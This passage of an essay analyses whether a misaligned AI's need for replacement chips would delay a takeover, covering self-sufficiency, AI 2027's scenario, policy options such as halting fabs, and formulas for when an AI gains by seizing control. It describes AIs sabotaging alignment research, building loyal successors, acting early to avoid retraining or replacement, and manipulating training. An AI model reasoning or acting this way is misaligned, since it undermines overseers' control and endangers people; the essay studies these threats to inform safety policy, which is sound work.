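where D is the electric charge needed per square centimetre, A is the area to draw and I is the current in the beam. Suppose D is 100 microcoulombs, A is 200 square centimetres on a standard wafer and I is one nanoampere, a small current suited to fine details. One layer would then take 20 million seconds, or about 230 days. If a wafer had 20 such layers and held 60 large AI chips, one machine could make fewer than five chips a year.

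A million electron-beam machines could make nearly 5 million chips a year. Under the same assumptions, a single EUV machine that exposed 200 wafers an hour would make slightly more than all of them combined. A company would therefore choose EUV, but an AI that couldn't build an EUV machine might still use electron-beam machines. Even if half of the chips were defective, a million of these machines could replace a tenth of a stock of about 24 million chips every year. That stock would be larger than the number of AI chips running at the end of 2025.

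Using electron-beam machines would solve only one problem in chipmaking, though. The AI would still need pure silicon, hundreds of chemicals, and equipment to deposit and etch materials. Each electron-beam machine would need a vacuum pump and control electronics, and anything that disturbed a wafer during its months under the beam could ruin it. The AI would also need memory chips. The simpler machines would mainly reduce how much highly specialised know-how it had to recover first.

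His critic guessed that rebuilding would take at least 300 to 3,000 years but gave no calculation. People took centuries to get from the first steam engines to modern chips, but they had to discover everything along the way, and an AI would start with their textbooks, tools and scrap metal. Lee's guess that restarting the fabs would take decades seems more reasonable if the machines survive. If the AI had to rebuild them from scrap with a few hundred clumsy robots, a century or more would not be surprising.

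Biology might let an AI avoid factories altogether. Cotra suggests that a superintelligence could direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines. She imagines these machines running the AIs' code, reproducing within hours and living on common elements like carbon and oxygen. If the first one weighed a trillionth of a gram and the population doubled every four hours, there would be a tonne of them in ten days, provided they had enough food, so the hard part would be inventing them.

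Living things already do parts of this. Bacteria copy themselves without a supply chain, and Byrnes points out that brains are computers that grow from plants and oxygen, so an AI might grow something similar in vats. But bacteria can't run an AI, and a brain takes years to become useful. Nobody knows whether one machine could combine the speed of bacteria with the abilities of a brain, or how an AI would move its own program and goals into it. Lee thinks enough smart AI would probably find a solution but could take decades to develop it. Cotra doesn't think anyone can confidently call this very unlikely, which is one reason her forecast is earlier than his.

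### Needing fewer people

Cotra regards complete self-sufficiency as a late milestone and thinks earlier ones may matter more for policy. She would like researchers to estimate, and track over time, how many people the AI population needs and how many of them must be experts. Once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could sustain it after a takeover.

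Lee guesses that making chips now takes tens of millions of people. To cut that number from 30 million to 3,000 in ten years, automation would have to halve it about every nine months. The first halvings might be easy, since many of these people do similar jobs in large workplaces. Later ones would require robots to replace people at thousands of scattered mines, substations and chemical plants, where Lee expects the last 1% of each job to be the hardest to automate.

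*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) also describes dependence as something that can decline gradually. It suggests that AI could build an industry in space or on Mars, where machines wouldn't need air or food and people would find it harder to interfere. Chips and other high-precision products would be among the last things this industry could make, so it would need supplies from Earth for a long time. People could stop it by refusing to launch those supplies.

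Cotra has also described three stages in the automation of any industry. The first is adequacy, when machines can produce something without people, however slowly. Farming has not reached it, because tractors and harvesters need people to operate them. The next is parity, when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people would. The last is supremacy, when removing the people would increase output. Chess has reached this stage, because human help would only make a chess computer play worse.

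For AI production, meaning everything from mines and power plants to finished chips, adequacy could be enough to keep an AI running. Suppose people disappeared and chip output fell by 99% from its 2026 level, to between 300,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents a year. If a tenth of the stock failed each year, the stock would shrink to 3 to 4 million, where production would match losses. That is about twice what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The AI would have lost most of its chips, but it could run on the rest indefinitely if the industry could also replace its own machines and robots.

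Nobody would know exactly when AIs became able to run an industry without people, because nobody would halt all human work in it just to find out. Cotra expects a period in which AIs and robots do most of the work and it's unclear whether the few remaining people are essential. An AI would face the same uncertainty, and if it killed those people and turned out to need them, it couldn't undo the mistake.

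Cotra expects AI research to pass through the three stages first, and thinks it could reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs would probably need far less data than today's systems to learn new skills, including how to control robots and make chips. After that, she thinks, automating production would mostly require deploying the AIs widely and building enough machines for them to control. That step could be slow. Lee's examples, delivery robots and self-driving cars, both took years to spread after they basically worked.

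AI production supremacy means that AIs and robots could run every part of their own supply chain better than people could. Cotra argues that they would then also be better at nearly any physical task with a measurable result, including blowing things up, which would leave people with almost nothing to contribute physically. She expects that by then every country would rely completely on an automated military, and that AIs that wanted to take over the world could do so trivially. An AI would need much less ability than this to survive without people.

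## How the need for replacement chips could set the date of a takeover

An AI that refused to act until it could make its own chips might wait for decades, while one willing to rely on captured production could move much sooner. How much the supply chain would delay a takeover depends on which of four dates is meant:

- the first date on which an AI could seize control with a fair chance of success;
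- the point of no return, after which people could no longer prevent the takeover or undo it;
- self-sufficiency, when the AI could survive if every human died;
- free expansion, when it could build as many chips, machines and power plants as it wanted without people's help or consent.

These dates could be years apart, and they need not come in this order. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover* argues that the date to worry about is the day people can no longer reduce the risk much, which may come years before any AI holds political power. In one of its examples, a superhuman AI is still contained, but nobody knows how to align it and other developers will soon release their own. If there is no time to persuade them to stop, people have already lost, even if the AIs take years to win. In another, AI earns so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing it down. So the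 point of no return could come before any AI was able to seize control.

The point of no return also depends on what people are prepared to do. It would come later for a government with a tested plan to cut power to its data centres than for one in which nobody could give the order.

The need for replacement chips hardly affects when a misaligned AI could seize control, because the attempt would probably end before many chips failed. But it directly delays when the AI could become self-sufficient and expand freely.

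How the need for replacement chips would affect the point of no return is harder to judge. Chip workers could in principle stop an AI that needed them by refusing to work, but only if enough of them saw a reason to refuse before the AI could prevent them from doing so. Mohseni's bargaining model also suggests that people could lose much of their leverage while the AI still partly depended on them.

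### The order of events in AI 2027

AI 2027 (2025) describes a scenario in which AIs gain control and become self-sufficient at different times. In September 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain has a misaligned AI, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any human. The company's researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their alignment work, but a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's.

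In the AI 2027 scenario, an AI called Agent-5 is advising senior officials by December 2027 and could plausibly launch a coup. It holds back because people could probably still "pull the plug", and instead gains influence through ordinary lobbying and office politics. That month is the last in which people have any plausible chance of keeping control.

People keep building the AI's industry throughout 2028. Workers who have lost their jobs move to special economic zones for high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million robots a month. In 2029, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart arrange to be replaced by a single AI that shares both of their goals. In mid-2030, that AI kills nearly everyone to make room for more factories.

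| Date | When it comes in AI 2027 | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Control could be seized | December 2027 | People could still shut the AI down |
| Point of no return | End of December 2027 | Officials have yet to trust the AI completely |
| Self-sufficiency | Not stated, but probably between late 2028 and mid-2030 | The AI needs more robots and factories |
| Free expansion | Mid-2030 | People occupy the remaining land |

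In a short summary of the scenario on the AI 2027 website, the AI releases its biological weapon once people have built enough robots. The need for human labour therefore helps keep people alive for about two and a half years after they have lost control, but it does nothing to preserve their control. The AI also has another reason to delay in the full story, where it waits longer than most people would so that it can gather more power and be more certain of success.

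Kokotajlo described a similar sequence in a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. A superintelligence would start by paying millions of people to work for it, and would convert car factories to make robots, which would then take over most of the work. He thinks a fully automated economy could eventually double in size every few weeks, because grass can grow that fast. But the comparison shows only that such growth is physically possible, and the economy would also have to make computer chips. AI 2027 assumes a doubling time of about a year for the robot economy of 2028.

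An AI might need its existing chips for less time than today's rates of progress suggest. Its software would probably be improving fastest around the time it became able to seize control, so it might learn to do human technicians' work within months. Building the machines for that work would take longer. In AI 2027, a superintelligence spends about two years building them, even with the willing help of two governments.

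The scenario also relies on a growing supply of chips. The AI 2027 compute forecast projects that the world's stock will grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million H100-equivalents, with 15 to 20 million at the leading company. Its figure for the end of 2026 is about 40 million, below the 50 to 60 million that buyers are now on course to have received by then.

However, only 6% of the leading company's chips run AI workers. These come to roughly 0.9 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents, fewer than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The company needs the rest mainly for experiments, training data, training runs and customers. New chips therefore matter more for creating a superintelligence than for running it during the takeover.

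The dates in AI 2027 now look early even to Kokotajlo, whose median forecast had moved to 2029 by the time of the interview. The time between events in the scenario doesn't depend on the starting year, but it does depend on people trusting the AI. Agent-5 can safely rely on human workers because hardly anyone with power wants to stop it, even though a newspaper has published the evidence against its predecessor. If officials had taken that evidence more seriously, they could have used Agent-5's dependence on human workers to resist it.

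### Whether an AI could afford to wait

An AI that could seize control before it was self-sufficient would have to decide whether to act at once or wait for better odds. Suppose it would succeed with probability p0 now, or with probability p1 if it waited T years. While it waits, people might catch it or retrain it, or another AI might overtake it. If h is the yearly rate of such events, the AI will still have its chance after T years with probability exp(−hT). It gains by waiting only if

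p1 × exp(−hT) > p0

which means that the longest wait worth accepting is

T = ln(p1 / p0) / h

With p0 = 0.3 and p1 = 0.9, an AI would wait up to 11 years if h were 0.1, but about 2 years if h were 0.5. If developers replaced their best model once a year on average and the AI couldn't pass on its goals, h would be about 1 and the AI would wait up to 13 months.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the inputs. But the formula shows how safe an AI would have to consider itself to wait for self-sufficiency. With the same odds, it would wait ten years only if h were below 0.11, and 50 years only if h were below about 0.02. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median forecast is 50 years.

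The need for chips affects p0 because a takeover succeeds only if the AI seizes control and then lasts until it can replace its hardware. Suppose its chance of seizing control is 90%, whether it acts now or later, and that by waiting it could become certain of its chip supply. The table below shows how long it would wait, depending on its chance of lasting if it acted now.

| Chance of lasting if it acts now | Chance of overall success now (p0) | Longest wait at h = 0.1 | Longest wait at h = 0.5 |
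|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 23 years | 4.6 years |
| 33% | 30% | 11 years | 2.2 years |
| 80% | 72% | 2.2 years | 5 months |

An AI that expected its chips to run out or its workforce to rebel might wait a long time before attempting a takeover, while one that was fairly confident of keeping TSMC's engineers at work would have little to gain from waiting. The timing of a takeover therefore depends more on whether the AI expects to keep captured fabs running, which is disputed, than on exactly when robots could run a fab.

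### Acting early to avoid replacement

The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Can the AI afford to wait* argues that a misaligned AI might have to act early because its developers are still changing it. Training could alter its goals by accident, even if the AI performed well on every task. Developers might also apply new alignment techniques, or abandon the model for a better one. People might not care if one strange goal replaced another, but the change could be a disaster for an AI with the first goal.

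The essay therefore expects an AI to compare the rate of "goal decay" with the rate at which its chances improve. The best time to act could fall between now and the point when its chances peak. Suppose an attempt's chance of success rises steadily from 30% to 90% over six years, and h is 0.2. Acting now gives the AI a 30% chance of success. Waiting all six years gives it only 27%, because it will probably have lost the opportunity by then. Its best plan is to act after two years, when an attempt would have a 50% chance of success. Its overall chance is then 34%, allowing for the risk of losing the opportunity first.

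A first attempt might then come from a much weaker AI than in most accounts of takeover. The essay suggests that this AI might still be worse than people at many kinds of thinking and have some of the odd failings of today's language models. People would have a better chance of defeating it, but they might have less warning than if it had waited to become self-sufficient.

An AI could avoid this pressure in several ways. Its goals might survive training if it already behaved as its developers wanted, or it might learn to manipulate the training process. It might also accept a successor whose goals were close enough to its own. In AI 2027, Agent-4 builds such a successor and deliberately does poor work on research that would lead to a different one. An AI that could do this would have a low h and could wait.

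Some replies to the essay question whether an AI would calculate so carefully. One commenter expects premature attacks because AIs will be overconfident. Another thinks that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would behave fairly rationally, although less capable ones might well do something reckless first. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a common view that a sophisticated model would find it very easy to tell good opportunities from bad ones and to spot traps people had set for it. If so, fewer AIs would attack too early by mistake, but some might still attack early because they expected no better chance.

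A further reply is that an AI weaker than the rest of the world combined would probably try other ways of reaching its goals before risking a violent takeover. The formula leaves this out because it gives no value to any outcome except takeover. An AI that could get much of what it wanted by trading with people would need better odds before it attacked.

### AIs with short horizons

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, offers a way to put numbers on AI Impacts's point that an AI without long-term goals has less reason to seize power. The model compares an AI that seizes control immediately with one that never tries. The AI receives a reward r for each period in which it keeps running, and values a reward one period later at γ times as much. People shut it down with probability q in each period. Seizing control costs C and always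 works. The values of the two choices are:

never seizing control = r / (1 − γ(1 − q))

seizing control now = γr / (1 − γ) − C

With γ at 0.99 and q at 0.01, not seizing control is worth about 50r to the AI and seizing it is worth about 99r − C. The AI therefore gains by seizing control if C is less than about 49r. But if γ is below about 0.91, it loses even if C is zero, because it gives up its reward for the current period and values later rewards too little to make up for that.

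In Saklakov's model, the AI keeps its full reward forever once it has won, which assumes that its hardware never wears out. Suppose instead that the reward is proportional to the number of working chips, and that a tenth of them fail each year without replacement. If each period is a month and the discount factor γ is 0.99, seizing control is then worth about 53r instead of 99r, and the gain before costs falls from 49r to about 2r. The gain is so small because the AI escapes a 1% monthly risk of shutdown but loses 0.9% of its chips each month.

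This calculation supports the supply-chain view, at least for an AI that wants as much computing as possible for as long as possible. It doesn't apply to an AI that needs only a few chips, can keep people making replacements, or has a single urgent task. Saklakov's AI earns the same reward in every period, but an AI that could get everything it wanted in one month by seizing a data centre would have no reason to care about the chips' condition a year later.

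Saklakov also argues that if people knew an AI would lose nothing by attacking, they would try to shut it down first, so there could be no stable peace. If the AI needed human chipmakers, it could have enough to lose to make peace stable, but only until it found another source of chips. As automated fabs came closer to working, the AI's prospects after a takeover would improve, but the risk that people would shut it down first could also rise.

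### Stopping the fabs

If AI needs new chips, governments might hope to delay a takeover by stopping chip production. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, examines whether they could stop it and so end the long trend towards more powerful and cheaper chips. Gwern notes that fewer than 14 companies do most of the world's chip manufacturing, and that the number able to make the most advanced chips fell from 20 to 5 over several generations of the technology. New chip factories cost billions of dollars, so nobody could easily replace them with small, hidden ones. Governments could therefore shut down the industry, though terrorists probably could not.

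Gwern's essay is about delaying brain emulation, not stopping misaligned AI. Brain emulation would run a copy of a human brain as software and probably need enormous computing power. Gwern doesn't argue that governments should delay it, and points out that slower hardware would make AI based on better algorithms more likely to arrive before brain emulation, because such AI might need much less computing.

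Stopping the fabs would also leave every existing chip running. American limits on chip exports to China have a similar weakness. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* explained that the limits affect the long-term supply of chips but don't immediately stop anyone from training advanced systems, which took around 20,000 chips at the time.

If chip production halted, the delay to the first date would depend mainly on software. Suppose an AI able to seize control would need 100 times as much effective computing as developers have now, counting both chips and software gains. If chips continued to grow 3.3-fold a year and software 3.2-fold, developers would reach that level in about two years. With software gains alone, they would need about four years, or slightly more if a tenth of the chips failed each year. But if software improved by only 9% a year without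 larger computers, they would need more than 50 years, and with the same rate of chip failures they would never reach it.

Chan and colleagues note that the evidence on software progress without more computing is mixed, so a halt could gain two years or several decades. It would help most if it came well before anyone had built an AI capable of takeover.

If such an AI already existed, a halt could make it act sooner. It would have less reason to wait for robots and automated fabs if governments stopped their construction. In the earlier example, if a halt cut the AI's future chance of success from 90% to 45%, the longest wait it would accept at an h of 0.1 would fall from 11 years to 4. The halt would lower the AI's chance of winning but also give people less time to find it.

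A halt would probably delay self-sufficiency for longer, because companies would stop automating their fabs, and experienced engineers would find other jobs and gradually forget what they knew. But an AI that took control during the halt could order the fabs to reopen and call the engineers back. Governments would delay self-sufficiency much longer by dismantling the fabs' machines than by switching them off.

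### Limiting the chips that already exist

Other proposals cover installed chips as well as new ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has studied what governments would need to stop AI progress. According to the newsletter Import AI, MIRI's researchers propose that governments track chips from the factory onwards, gather computing into a few secure, registered data centres, and inspect any site with significant computing power. Such controls would directly affect the first two dates, since a misaligned AI would have trouble using many chips in secret, and inspectors would know which sites to shut down.

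Plan A, a proposal by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, takes a similar approach. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes the plan's timetable, in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its computing capacity, inspectors would count chips, and developers could train models only in audited data centres.

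In Gan's own model, such a pause would become harder to maintain if the fabs kept running. He considers two countries that have stopped advancing their AI, one six months behind the other. If the one behind secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it resumed two years later, it would need only 5.7 months, because he assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months. In his example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would be worth its cost to both countries for only about 19 months, or 32 if it were half as expensive, whereas Plan A's pause lasts five years.

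These results depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, and they concern rival governments, not a misaligned AI. But inspectors looking for an AI's secret work would face a similar problem. If a forbidden training run needed 10% of a country's chips at the start of a pause, the same run would need only 0.6% after two years of such growth. Halting chip production as well would prevent this growth from making the run easier to hide, although better software could still reduce the number of chips it needs.

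A milder option is to limit how companies use their chips. In a later interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo suggested requiring companies, for example, to use 80% of their computing for customers and at most 20% for research and development. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between inference and research in 2025, so this rule would have cut its research computing by 60%. If its total computing then grew 3.3-fold a year, its research computing would return to its previous level in about nine months. The rule would also leave most of the chips running AI workers, which a misaligned AI could misuse.

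Governments could go further and remove the chips. They could pay chipmakers to close and offer owners more than their chips were worth. Removing 99% of the H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would have left 160,000, fewer than the 200,000 chips that Sable starts with. Each year of continued production makes removal harder. If 55 million were in use, governments would have to remove 99.7% to leave 160,000.

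An agreement between countries to give up chips would probably miss some. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that it would need to cover only a very large majority of chips, because a hidden data centre would then be too small to pose a huge threat. That is reasonable for rival countries, whose strength depends on how much computing each has relative to the other. But if people gave up most of their chips, they would have fewer AIs of their own to use against a misaligned one, and its absolute number of workers would matter more. At Epoch AI's median estimate, 160,000 H100-equivalents could run about 2.3 million workers. If software somehow kept improving 3.2-fold a year on so few chips, those chips could do the work of the whole 2025 stock within four years. Governments would then have to restrict software research too, which is harder for inspectors to monitor than chips.
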